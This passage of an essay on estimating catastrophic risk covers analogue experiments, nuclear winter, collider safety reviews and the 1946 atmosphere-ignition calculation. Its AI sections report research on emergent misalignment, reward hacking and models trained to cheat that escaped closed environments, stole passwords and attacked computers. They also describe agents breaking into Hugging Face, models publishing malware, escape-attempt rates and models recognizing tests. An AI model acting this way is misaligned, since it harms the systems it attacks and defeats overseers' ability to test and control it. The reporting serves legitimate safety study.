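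Cotra's figure describes distance along a path, whereas the NRC's scores are probabilities of reaching the end. An event could complete nine steps out of ten and still have a tiny score if the tenth were almost impossible. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* describes warning levels from 0 (normal operation) to 5 (a fundamental failure of control). Such a scale ranks events by seriousness but does not give the chance of moving from one level to the next.

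To calculate that chance, analysts would need an event tree, and nobody has one that both sides accept. A reactor has a known set of safety systems, and engineers can test its pumps and generators often enough to estimate how frequently they fail. With AI, people disagree about what stands between a break-in like this one and a catastrophe, and about whether AI systems would ever try to cause one. Any estimates would go out of date quickly, since each new model may have different abilities and inclinations. Safeguards against AI may also fail together, because agents can look for a way around each one. At OpenAI, agents took only a day to find a new way to communicate after the company closed the old one.

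A list of smaller incidents would at least show how often agents take each early step and what stops them. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the worst. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026, would require much less. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* explains that companies would have to report only a few kinds of severe event, such as ten or more deaths or $100 million in damage, and only if they happened outside structured testing. The Hugging Face break-in began in a structured test. The NRC, by contrast, screens 100 to 200 reports from reactor operators each year and discards about 85% of them in the first round.

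## Small-scale and laboratory analogues

An analogue is a smaller, safer or simply different system that researchers study because they expect it to behave like the one they care about. Shipbuilders tow model hulls through tanks, and medical researchers test new drugs on mice. A few analogues occur naturally, such as the cosmic ray collisions that physicists compare with those in particle accelerators. An analogue of a civilization-ending catastrophe would let people study the danger without causing the catastrophe, but it is useful only if what they learn also holds for the real thing.

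### When a result carries over

Towing tanks work because the same physics shapes the waves around a small hull and a large one. Engineers also know how the results scale. A model one twenty-fifth as long as the ship makes waves of the same shape when it moves at one-fifth of the ship's speed. Friction doesn't follow this rule, so engineers calculate it separately. The performance of the finished ships then gives them an independent check on the whole method.

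Analogies in medicine are often looser. In 1934 a pharmacologist named Schaumann noticed that meperidine made mice curl their tails into an S, which only morphine had done before. The two drugs also had similar chemical structures, so Schaumann guessed that meperidine would be a narcotic in people, and it was. Thébault (2016), *What Can We Learn From Analogue Experiments?*, classes the guess as a speculative inference, which gives scientists a reason to investigate but does not confirm anything.

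An experiment is internally valid if what researchers learn is true of the system they tested, and externally valid if it also holds for the systems they want to know about. People can eventually check external validity for a ship or a drug by trying the real thing, but they can't do that for a civilization-ending catastrophe.

### Black holes and running water

Physicists have the same difficulty with black holes. In the 1970s Stephen Hawking calculated that a black hole should give off faint heat. One with the mass of the Sun would be about a hundred million times colder than the background radiation that fills space, so nobody expects to detect its heat directly. In 1981 William Unruh proposed studying moving fluids instead. If water drains away faster than sound can travel through it, no sound can escape upstream, much as no light can escape from a black hole. Equations of the same form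 describe both, and they predict that such a "dumb hole" (meaning mute) should give off faint sound. In 2016 Jeff Steinhauer reported observing such sound in an ultracold gas.

*Hawking Radiation and Analogue Experiments* (Dardashti, Hartmann and colleagues, 2016) quotes two physicists with opposite views of such work. Steinhauer called it "experimental confirmation of Hawking's prediction", while Daniel Harlow thought it "won't teach us anything about black holes".

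Hawking's calculation is open to doubt because it traces the radiation back to waves so short that known physics may not apply to them. Fluids pose a similar problem, because a theory that treats a fluid as continuous fails at the scale of atoms. *Confirmation via Analogue Simulation* (Dardashti, Thébault and Winsberg, 2017) argues that experiments on several different fluids could confirm Hawking's prediction. If all of them show the effect, it probably doesn't depend on the small-scale physics, and black holes should radiate too.

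Crowther, Linnemann and Wüthrich (2018), in *What we cannot learn from analogue experiments*, reply that this begs the question. Physicists know that the equations describe the fluids because they have tested them on fluids, but nobody has tested them on black holes. So the experiments can confirm that anything that fits the theory will radiate, but not that real black holes fit it. If the experiments could confirm that too, Crowther et al. argue, enough laboratory work could make us almost certain about black holes "without ever looking at a black hole".

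Nappo and Cangiotti (2025), in *What's so special about black hole simulations?*, think this objection rules out too much. Galileo inferred that the Moon has mountains because markings on its surface resembled the shadows that mountains cast on Earth. He had to assume that light travels in straight lines there, which nobody had confirmed, but the resemblance was still evidence. Nappo and Cangiotti adopt three conditions for this kind of inference from the philosopher Mary Hesse. The two systems must have physical similarities, not just equations of the same form, and those similarities must be relevant to what causes the effect. There must also be no known or expected difference that would undermine the comparison.

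A simple calculation helps to show what is at stake. Suppose there is a probability *t* that the analogue and the target share the relevant mechanism, in which case both show the effect or neither does. If they do not share it, the analogue shows the effect half the time, whatever the target does. Experimenters then establish beyond doubt that the analogue shows the effect. The likelihood ratio in favour of the target showing it too is

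(*t* + (1 − *t*)/2) / ((1 − *t*)/2) = (1 + *t*)/(1 − *t*)

| Probability that the mechanism is shared | Likelihood ratio | A starting probability of 5% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2 | 6% |
| 50% | 3 | 14% |
| 90% | 19 | 50% |
| 99% | 199 | 91% |

Only evidence that the analogue and its target share a mechanism can raise these figures. Repeating the experiment cannot, because its result is already certain. Experiments on very different fluids may provide some of this evidence, but Dardashti and colleagues found that the support levels off as more analogues are added. Crowther and colleagues would say that work on fluids alone gives no grounds for connecting them to black holes. Their objection is strongest when nobody has independent evidence about the target.

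### Nuclear winter

Nobody can test a nuclear winter, but people have observed analogues of some of its steps. In the standard account, nuclear weapons set cities on fire, and the fires send soot into the stratosphere, above the rain that would wash it out. The soot spreads around the world and blocks sunlight, which ruins harvests. In the climate models described in *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system*, cooling begins within weeks and is most severe two to three years after the war.

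In 1991 Carl Sagan and some other scientists who had worked on nuclear winter applied similar reasoning to a smaller case, warning that smoke from burning oil wells in Kuwait might rise high enough to disrupt the climate and harm farming in South Asia. Retreating Iraqi troops did set fire to hundreds of wells. The smoke darkened the sky around the Persian Gulf and cooled the region, but little of it reached the stratosphere, and the wider disaster did not happen.

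This was a real failure, because the scientists made the prediction in advance and it concerned a step that nuclear winter depends on. The failure is much weaker evidence about what soot would do in the stratosphere, since so little got there. The comparison is also limited by scale, because oil wells burn as many separate fires, whereas a burning city might produce one huge fire with a far stronger updraft.

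Forest fires have since provided more worrying evidence. Schiff, in *Nuclear Winter Update*, cites satellite measurements of smoke that Canadian fires sent into the stratosphere in 2017. The smoke kept rising once there, because soot absorbs sunlight and warms the air around it. But forests burn differently from cities, and these fires produced far less soot than modellers expect from a large nuclear war. Researchers still dispute how much soot burning cities would send up, and some at Los Alamos National Laboratory have argued that the effects on the climate would be less severe than other modellers predict.

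In 2021, the US Congress asked for an assessment of the environmental effects of nuclear war (Ross, *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, 2025). The resulting National Academies report, *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), considers four scenarios, from a single explosion to large exchanges. It follows the effects from fuel and fires through rising smoke to the climate and society, but leaves out radioactive fallout. It found major uncertainties and gaps in the data at every stage, and recommended that several groups of modellers work on the same problems and compare their results. That would expose mistakes in particular models, but the models could all agree and still be wrong if they started with the wrong amount of soot.

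### Giving an AI model a dangerous trait

AI researchers also make analogues by deliberately training a dangerous trait into a model and studying what happens. They call the trained model a "model organism", after the mice and flies that biologists use. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) explains that researchers do this because, when bad behaviour arises by itself, they often do not know what is going on in the model and cannot easily rule out other causes.

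Nappo and Cangiotti point out that biologists can generalize from model organisms largely because living things share ancestors. AI models have a comparable connection, because companies build most of them from similar networks and train them in similar ways. A shared mechanism is therefore more plausible between two AI models than between water and a black hole.

The best-known experiment of this kind is in Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They fine-tuned (further trained) OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks where the assistant always supplied code with a security flaw and did not mention it. The resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also began to give harmful answers in conversations that had nothing to do with code. Its answers included a statement that AIs should enslave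 humans and a suggestion to a bored user that expired medicines might make them feel woozy. On eight selected questions, it gave harmful answers 20% of the time, while the original model never did. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment.

Betley and colleagues compared the model trained on insecure code with three others to find the cause of its misbehavior. One was trained on secure code, and another was trained to stop refusing harmful requests. The third was trained on the same insecure code, but in its examples the user had asked for the flaws, for instance to teach a class. None of the three misbehaved in a similar way. The third comparison is the most informative because the code was identical. The researchers suspect that the apparent intention behind the code matters more than the code itself. They also accept that their tests may not predict whether a model could do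 harm in practice.

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, later reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models after training them on insecure code. They also point out that the 20% rate came from questions that Betley and colleagues had picked because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%.

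| | Evidence that the effect is robust | Evidence that it is limited |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Bad medical, financial and sports advice also cause it | Insecure code failed to cause it consistently in 10 of 12 open models |
| Controls | Matched harmless training causes almost none | Changing only the format of the data cut it by about half on average |
| Prevention | Betley and colleagues doubted that stopping training early would work | Schreiber and Goldstein prevented it that way in 5 of 7 cases, at little cost to the task |

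The figure for matched training comes from *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), which tested eight models and 13 sets of training data on 3,202 questions and prompts. It scored eight kinds of bad behaviour separately, including deception, discrimination and flattery. Models with almost the same overall rate of bad behaviour could differ greatly in which kinds they showed, so a single percentage is a poor basis for predicting what a new model will do.

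The result about formats comes from *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* by Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), who also made the most useful advance in explaining the mechanism. They measured how close each test question was to the harmful training examples inside the model before any harmful training. The closer the question, the worse the model's answer tended to be after that training. The correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could predict its later scores.

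Researchers can partly predict which questions will bring out the bad behaviour in a given model, but this does not yet let them predict how a larger model will behave. Li and colleagues also found that the internal pattern linked to misalignment in one model sometimes did not apply to another. When they used the pattern from a model trained on insecure code to try to correct a model trained on bad medical advice, the second model behaved worse. *How to train your model organism* (2026) cites a related finding by Szablewski and colleagues, that what researchers learn from a model organism's internal workings depends strongly and unpredictably on how they trained it.

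### Cheating that spreads

Models often learn to cheat without anyone intending it, whereas few companies would train a model on insecure code by accident. Much of their training is trial and error, in which an automatic grader rewards success. Reward hacking means getting the reward without doing the task as intended, for example by tampering with the tests that check a program. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from MIRI, the research institute Yudkowsky co-founded, reports that today's agents often do this, sometimes while repeating the instruction that forbids it.

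In late 2025 Anthropic reported that models that learned to cheat on coding tasks from its real training programme then misbehaved on unrelated tasks. Golechha, Black and Bloom looked for the same effect at the UK AI Security Institute and report finding some of it in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*.

In a larger follow-up experiment at Anthropic, *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model about as large as the company's Opus models on 80 real training tasks that they knew it could cheat on. They meant the result to resemble what might happen if a company made little effort to prevent cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its closed environment, stole passwords and attacked other organizations' computers to find an answer key. The version from before this training never made an unauthorized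 attack.

The model's bad behaviour was limited. Qi and colleagues found no sign that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or seek rewards beyond the task at hand, and it behaved well when there was no clear grader to satisfy. This is reassuring about its aims but a problem for testing, because ordinary tests of its behaviour gave little hint that anything was wrong.

Anthropic also built a simplified copy of the Hugging Face break-in to see which models would take part. The exploits were deliberately easy, so the test measured willingness more than skill. A model trained to cheat carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while eight of the company's regular models never did. The error bar spans 26% to 52%, which is consistent with about 50 runs. If the regular models also had 50 runs each, any one of them could still have an attack rate of up to about 6%, by the rule of three.

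The contrast is good evidence that learning to cheat can make a model willing to attack. It does not show that this is why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and Qi and colleagues call it only a plausible risk factor. They designed their simulations after the break-in, so the match with real events is an explanation after the fact. Anthropic's 2025 study deserves more credit here because it linked cheating in training to wider misbehaviour months before the break-in.

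### Lessons from a chimpanzee

Some researchers think this field reads too much into its results. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), also from the UK AI Security Institute, compares research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. Scheming means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that the developers did not intend. In the best-known ape case, later study of video recordings suggested that a chimpanzee called Nim had mostly been copying his teachers. Summerfield and colleagues say the ape researchers attributed too many human traits to the animals, relied on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory. They urge AI researchers to avoid the same mistakes.

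The criticism that the evidence is anecdotal applies less well to the best recent experiments. A chatbot's remark about enslaving humans is an anecdote, but Betley and colleagues used three comparison groups, and Domingues and colleagues used thousands of test items. The warning was still needed, because Schreiber and Goldstein found that the selected questions gave a figure more than three times the one from questions chosen beforehand.

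For example, Anthropic once attributed too much to its models. In July 2026 it disclosed that Claude models had attacked real computers during hacking exercises that were connected to the internet by mistake. It said the models appeared to have believed that the targets were part of a simulation. Anthropic later withdrew this, saying it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own account. When researchers reran part of one incident with stronger signs that the targets were real, the model, Claude Mythos 5, mostly continued and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable.

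Theory remains the weakest part of this research. One popular explanation of emergent misalignment is that the model takes on an evil character. Li and colleagues dispute this, because models that were only told to play such a character did not show the same link between distance and harmfulness. Domingues and colleagues note that supporters of each explanation have used different models and data, so nobody has been able to properly compare them.

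One reply to Summerfield and colleagues, which does not depend on mental language, is that the behaviour matters whatever causes it. Hugging Face had to remove the intruders whether or not they wanted anything. But predicting what a more powerful model will do still requires the right explanation. A model that seeks only a grader's approval may be harmless where there is no grader, while one with lasting goals of its own may not be.

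### Ten dollars and a billion

Yudkowsky's comparison between lending someone ten dollars and lending them a billion dollars meets Hesse's first two conditions, because the borrower is the same person both times. It fails the third, because the borrower knows which loan is worth stealing. A capable AI may likewise recognize when it is being tested.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, described similar problems in *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* (2022). He named one after King Lear, who learned how his daughters would treat him only after giving them his kingdom. He compared another to studying medicine using only laboratory mice. Today's models may lack some of the abilities that would make later ones dangerous, so experiments on them may never reveal the problem that matters.

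Both comparisons show why good behaviour under test is weaker evidence than it looks, but neither shows that an AI would turn on people once it could. Most borrowers would probably still repay a larger loan, and drugs that are safe in mice are often safe in people.

Anthropic has already encountered this problem on a small scale. Its pre-release checks did not reveal how badly Claude Mythos 5 would behave in one incident, in which the model published malicious software that 15 real systems installed. The company had never run a test in which a hacking exercise was impossible to complete and there were mixed signs of whether it was real. It has since built one, and Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30%.

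Those newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is unsure how well the 30% figure predicts what they would do in real situations. A model may behave worse in a test it identifies as a simulation, where nothing is at stake, so alarming results can fail to carry over to reality just as reassuring ones can.

Experiments that induce a trait on purpose also cannot show how often ordinary training produces it. They show only that a kind of training can. Crowther and colleagues accept that analogue experiments can provide this kind of proof of concept. It is useful because some people deny that AI systems could behave this way at all. Andreessen, for example, argues that AI cannot want anything, which gives no reason to expect that training a chatbot on insecure code would make it recommend violence.

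### Predictions made in advance

Researchers could make a stronger case for transfer by showing that results follow a regular trend as models become more capable. There is some evidence of such a trend for emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues found almost never in weaker models, about 20% of the time in GPT-4o and about 50% in the newer GPT-4.1. Schreiber and Goldstein found a correlation of 0.67 between a model's size and how strongly training on insecure code affected it, and the only two open models consistently affected each had more than 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). But other researchers have produced the effect in models as small as half a billion parameters by training them on harmful advice. The size at which it appears therefore depends on the training data, and nobody yet has a scaling rule like the one for ships.

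A trend can also break. Anthropic measured how often its models tried to get out of a closed environment during ordinary technical work.

| Model | Runs with an attempt to get out |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0% |

A forecast extrapolated from the first three rows would have put Mythos 5 below 35%. Anthropic changed its training between models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of capability. But companies always change their training, so a method for predicting the next model has to account for those changes. Anthropic thinks that removing tasks on which models could cheat has helped its recent models. If that explains the improvement, the company should be able to predict how the next model will do.

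Researchers could publish such forecasts before anyone tests the larger model, naming the test, the expected rate and the result that would prove them wrong. Optimists and pessimists could both take part, and the most useful tests would be those for which they predict different results. Sagan and his colleagues did something like this in 1991, and people learned more from their failed prediction than they would have from an explanation offered after the fires.

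The most useful forecasts would be about changes that are expected to stop results from carrying over from smaller models to larger ones. For example, researchers could predict how a model's behaviour will change when it becomes better at recognizing tests, or when it gains real access to valuable systems with reliable safeguards in place. If predictions from smaller models kept succeeding through several such changes, it would be more likely that smaller and larger models share a mechanism, and every earlier experiment would be stronger evidence. Predictions about a model that could overpower humanity would still be extrapolations, but they would be better supported than any that can be made today. If the predictions from smaller models kept failing, developers would have little reason to trust either good or bad results from weaker models.

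## Natural events that have already run the experiment

Before two particle colliders started up, physicists had to show that neither would destroy the Earth. They could not settle this by running the machines, so they argued that similar collisions had already happened naturally a vast number of times, in places where astronomers would have noticed a disaster.

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York smashes gold nuclei together at almost the speed of light. In July 1999, shortly before the collider was due to start, *Scientific American* printed a letter about whether it might create black holes. In his reply, the physicist Frank Wilczek added, apparently as an afterthought according to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), that RHIC might produce something called a strangelet. Wilczek thought a disaster was not plausible, but the media took up the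 question, and Brookhaven's director had him and three other physicists review the danger.

A strangelet is a hypothetical lump of matter that contains many strange quarks as well as the two lighter kinds found in ordinary atoms. A stable, negatively charged strangelet would attract nearby nuclei, absorb them and grow, perhaps until it had converted the whole planet. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999) estimated in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* that the converted Earth would be a ball with a radius of about 100 metres. People also feared that a collision might trigger vacuum decay, the hypothetical collapse of empty space, or create a tiny black hole that would swallow the Earth. Jaffe, Busza and colleagues dismissed black holes at RHIC in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, because gravity in the collisions would be at least 10²² times too weak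 to form one.

### Counting collisions

Cosmic rays are protons and heavier nuclei that cross space at nearly the speed of light, and the most energetic carry far more energy than any collider can give a particle. Suppose *N* natural collisions at least as dangerous as a collider's have occurred without a disaster, and the collider will produce *n*. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the collider's total risk is about 3*n*/*N*. The physicists in this debate used *n*/*N* instead.

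In 1983, Piet Hut and Martin Rees used cosmic-ray collisions to bound the risk that a particle collider would trigger vacuum decay. Jaffe and colleagues report that Hut and Rees found about 10⁴⁷ comparable collisions between heavy nuclei had happened near enough and long enough ago for the effects to have reached us. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) would produce about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years, which puts the bound on the probability of triggering vacuum decay at 2 × 10⁻³⁶. That calculation uses the count for iron, but RHIC collides gold. Nuclei as heavy as gold are about 100,000 times rarer among cosmic rays, so collisions between two of them are about ten billion times rarer, and the bound rises to 2 × 10⁻²⁶.

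The type of nucleus matters because the natural collisions must resemble the artificial ones. In the memoir *Spacetime and vacuum as seen from Moscow*, a physicist who worked on vacuum decay in the 1970s describes taking comfort from the violent collisions of the early universe. Another physicist objected, "Nobody had collided two nuclei of lead." The early universe contained no lead, but cosmic rays contain heavy nuclei.

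Nobody could have observed vacuum decay elsewhere and survived, so this bound relies on our own survival. Anyone who distrusts such evidence can use Tegmark and Bostrom's separate bound, based on when the Earth formed. Some physicists now also use the absence of vacuum decay to test theories. Mack and McNees (2018), in *Bounds on extra dimensions from micro black holes*, consider theories in which cosmic rays would create tiny black holes that set off vacuum decay. They argue that it may be possible to rule out some of those theories because no decay has reached us.

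Strangelets and black holes are easier to study because they could destroy another planet without destroying the Earth. Tegmark and Bostrom note that if a planet in our solar system had collapsed into a black hole, astronomers would still detect its pull on the other planets. This evidence would be misleading only if the collapse also threw out particles that destroyed the Earth. Planets around other stars help address this problem, because astronomers have seen some of them block part of their star's light, and a collapsed planet would be too small to do that.

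### The Moon and the problem of speed

The Moon has no atmosphere to shield it, and its surface is rich in iron. Jaffe and colleagues calculated that iron nuclei from space have struck iron nuclei there about 10²⁸ times at the energies of an earlier Brookhaven machine. If any of those collisions had made a dangerous strangelet that came to rest, the Moon would now be strange matter.

The weak point is the assumption that the strangelets came to rest. In a collider, two beams meet head-on, so whatever they produce may be almost stationary. On the Moon, a fast nucleus hits a stationary one, and the product keeps moving at close to the speed of light. Dar and colleagues estimated that a strangelet moving at more than about a tenth of the speed of light would probably break up when it hit another nucleus. The Moon might therefore have survived because its strangelets broke up, while one made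 at RHIC would come to rest intact.

Dar and colleagues avoided this difference by considering the occasional head-on collisions between cosmic rays in space. Slow strangelets from these collisions would drift in the gas between the stars until new stars formed from it. A strangelet inside a star would consume it and release even more energy than a supernova, the explosion of a dying star. Astronomers see only a few supernovae per thousand years in a typical galaxy, so Dar and colleagues put the chance of making such a strangelet at less than 1 in 10¹⁹ per collision.

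Jaffe and colleagues report that other people then found a gap in this argument too. A strangelet might survive the ten-millionth of a second it would need to stop and start growing at RHIC, but decay long before a star could form around it. The Moon argument does not have this gap, because a strangelet made there would hit matter immediately. But if strangelets were both short-lived and always slow when made in a head-on collision, neither argument would work. Jaffe and colleagues considered such assumptions contrived, but accepted that there was "no totally satisfactory, totally empirical limit" on the risk.

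### How small the risk had to be

The table gives the bounds for ten years of RHIC. The first four come from Jaffe and colleagues and the last from Dar and colleagues. The right-hand column shows each bound multiplied by the six billion people alive at the time.

| Natural collisions used | Upper bound on the chance of destroying the Earth | Expected deaths at that bound |
|---|---|---|
| Iron hitting iron on the Moon, at the earlier machine's energy | 1 in 50 billion | 0.12 |
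| Nuclei as heavy as gold hitting iron on the Moon, at the earlier machine's energy | 1 in 500,000 | 12,000 |
| Iron hitting iron on the Moon, at RHIC's energy | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |
| Nuclei as heavy as gold hitting iron on the Moon, at RHIC's energy | no useful bound | no useful bound |
| Very heavy nuclei hitting each other in space, at RHIC's energy | 1 in 50 million | 120 |

Requiring natural collisions on the Moon to match RHIC's more closely leaves fewer of them to count and weakens the bound. Jaffe and colleagues thought the first row was the relevant one, because theory suggests that lower energies are better for making strangelets and that iron is nearly as good as gold.

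A 1 in 50 million chance of killing six billion people amounts to 120 expected deaths. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent argued that nobody would have approved RHIC if it were certain to kill exactly 120 people, so a 1 in 50 million chance of killing everyone should be at least as unacceptable. British guidelines for nuclear waste aimed to keep the yearly risk to a small group of people below one in a million. Kent calculated that applying this rule consistently to six billion people would require a yearly risk far below 1 in 10¹⁵. Counting the future generations who would never live would lower the limit to about 1 in 10²².

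The physicists had also described their results badly. Dar and colleagues wrote that it was safe to run RHIC for 500 million years, but their bound allows one expected catastrophe in that time, or about a 63% chance of at least one. The first version of the review by Jaffe and colleagues said that some bounds left "a comfortable margin of error". Kent points out that these bounds allowed a chance of about 1 in 10,000 of destroying the Earth.

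Kent later suggested how this mistake might have happened. With the revised figures in the third row, if RHIC were almost certain to make a dangerous strangelet, the Moon should have produced about 100,000 of them, and its survival would be almost impossible. But if RHIC had a 1 in 100,000 chance of making one, we would expect the Moon to have produced only one, and it would have had about a 37% chance of producing none and surviving. The Moon's survival is therefore overwhelming evidence against near-certain disaster but very little evidence against a small chance of it.

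Kent said that these figures are upper bounds, not estimates, and that the true risk may well be zero. In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, Kent (2000) also noted that the gaps in the cosmic-ray arguments do not affect the theoretical reasons for thinking that RHIC could not make dangerous strangelets. After Kent's criticism, Jaffe and colleagues removed the reassuring descriptions, said they were not trying to decide what risk was acceptable, and relied mainly on theory. But Kent understood that the US government had authorized RHIC partly on the basis of the original version, and Brookhaven's website still directed readers to that version in April 2003. Kent wanted people to agree on an acceptable risk before such an experiment and to involve experts with no stake in it.

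### Dead stars and black holes

In 2008 CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, was about to start the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which would collide protons at higher energies than any earlier collider. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, calculated that cosmic rays had already produced the equivalent of the LHC's whole programme of collisions about 100,000 times on Earth and about 10³¹ times across the visible universe.

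By then RHIC had collided copper nuclei, which are close in size to iron nuclei. The collisions produced particles with at least as wide a range of speeds as Jaffe and colleagues had assumed for strangelets, which made it less likely that every strangelet on the Moon had been too fast to survive.

Black holes were now the main worry. Standard theory rules them out at the LHC, but some theories with extra dimensions of space allow them. Physicists expect any such black hole to evaporate almost instantly through Hawking radiation, but nobody has observed this radiation from a real black hole. *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (Giddings and Mangano, 2008) therefore examines what would happen if the black holes did not evaporate.

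The Earth's gravity might capture a slow black hole made by the LHC, but one made by a cosmic ray would be moving at nearly the speed of light. An electrically charged one would lose energy to the matter around it and stop inside the Earth or, if it were heavier, inside the Sun. A neutral one would interact only through gravity, so it would collide about once while crossing the entire Earth, and even the Sun would not stop it. The survival of the Earth and the Sun is therefore poor evidence that neutral black holes from the LHC would be safe.

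Giddings and Mangano considered white dwarfs and neutron stars, remains of dead stars so dense that even a fast, neutral black hole would stop inside them. In theories with extra dimensions, gravity is unusually strong at very short distances, and how fast a trapped black hole grows depends on how far this extra strength extends. If it extends less than about 20 nanometres (billionths of a metre), the black hole would not threaten the Earth within the Sun's remaining lifetime. If it extends further, the Earth could be in danger, but black holes made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed white dwarfs that astronomers know have survived for more than a billion years. The white dwarfs rule out any distance above about 1.5 nanometres, so the two arguments together cover every distance, and both apply between about 1.5 and 20 nanometres.

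Giddings and Mangano also made pessimistic assumptions wherever they were unsure. They assumed that a black hole would grow as fast as possible inside the Earth and as slowly as possible inside a star, and they allowed for magnetic fields that might keep cosmic rays away from the star's surface. This is much closer to the standard Kent had asked for. Four of the five people who wrote the 2008 safety review worked at CERN, but CERN also had a committee of 20 outside scientists examine it. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) notes that physicists never published a probability for a black hole disaster at the LHC, and any such figure would have to include the chance that the safety argument was wrong.

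### Looking for a natural experiment on AI

AI has no equivalent of cosmic rays, because nothing in nature trains neural networks. *N* in the formula is therefore zero, and the formula gives no bound. This does not show that AI is dangerous, but its developers cannot defend it the way CERN defended the LHC.

Alien AI, if it exists, would be the closest match. Tegmark and Bostrom include hostile robots that colonize space in their list of hazards that could destroy life on a planet. If many civilizations had built AI that killed them and then spread through space, some of it might have reached us by now. Its absence is only slight evidence that this does not happen often, because civilizations may be very rare, or an AI that destroyed its makers may have stayed where it was. Nobody knows whether any other civilization has ever built AI, whereas physicists can measure how many cosmic rays hit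 the Moon.

People can study the effect humans have had on other species. Gorillas are much stronger than humans, yet their survival now depends on what humans decide. People have wiped out many species without hostility towards them, often because they wanted the land. Neanderthals disappeared about 40,000 years ago, after modern humans had spread into Europe, although researchers dispute how much modern humans contributed.

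The history of humans and gorillas is good evidence that a more intelligent species can take control from a physically stronger one, which is one of the things an AI catastrophe would require. It is much weaker evidence of how likely such a catastrophe is, because only one species has reached this position and we can't calculate a rate from a single case. AI developers also try to design their models, test them, and keep only those that treat people well, and gorillas did none of this with humans. Human dominance over gorillas is about equally probable whether or not the developers' methods work, so it is almost no evidence about whether they do.

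Dogs are a better comparison in this respect, because people bred them from wolves and favoured the animals that behaved well. The result is mostly reassuring, but dogs could not have overpowered humanity, so breeders could make mistakes for thousands of years without risking a catastrophe.

Armies provide many more cases in which the weaker side depends on the stronger side's restraint. Most armies could overthrow the government that pays them but in most years do not, though many coups have succeeded. Historians can count the coups and study what made them more likely. But soldiers are human and have to live in the country they take over, and a country can recover from a coup. Giddings and Mangano could correct for the difference between cosmic rays and the LHC by calculating how far a fast black hole would travel through a white dwarf before it stopped. Nobody knows how to make a similar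 correction for the differences between an army and an AI.

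## Calculation from known mechanisms

When physicists asked whether an atomic bomb could ignite the Earth's atmosphere, they had no similar natural event to compare it with, so they calculated the answer. Anyone who understands how a danger works can try the same approach. Some such calculations were about events that have since happened or failed to happen, so we can check how accurate they were.

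### Setting fire to the air

In 1942, at a meeting of bomb scientists in Berkeley, Edward Teller asked whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere. Most of the air is nitrogen. If a bomb made it hot enough, nitrogen nuclei would fuse and release energy, which might heat the surrounding air enough for the reaction to spread around the world. Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, recount that Hans Bethe, who headed the theory division at Los Alamos, thought a chain reaction very unlikely. But nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so physicists could not rule it out when they tested the first bomb in July 1945.

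Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the argument in a secret report in August 1946. The reaction can spread only if fusion supplies energy to very hot air faster than radiation removes it, so they compared the two rates. Two nitrogen nuclei that fuse release up to 17.7 million electronvolts. The resulting fast nuclei pass some of this energy to electrons, which emit it as X-rays. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so the energy escapes instead of heating more air.

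Konopinski and his co-authors called the losses divided by the gains the "safety factor". It was very large at lower temperatures but fell as the air got hotter, to a minimum of about 1.6 at just over 100 billion degrees.

The real margin was much wider than 1.6, which would be small with everyone's life at stake. The calculation was designed to overstate the danger. It assumed that nuclei always fused if they collided hard enough, and that every fusion released the maximum energy. The 1.6 also excluded a second kind of energy loss, in which hot electrons give up energy to light. No bomb could have heated enough air to the dangerous temperature. To keep the reaction going, a bomb would have to heat a ball of air 57 metres in radius, which would take the energy from more than a million kilograms of uranium or plutonium. The first bomb contained about six kilograms. Even so, the report recommended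 further work because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

In the early 1950s, Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure how readily nitrogen and oxygen nuclei fuse. For security reasons, nobody told the experimenters directly why the measurements mattered. According to Wiescher and Langanke, the results showed that fusion was less likely than the 1946 report had assumed.

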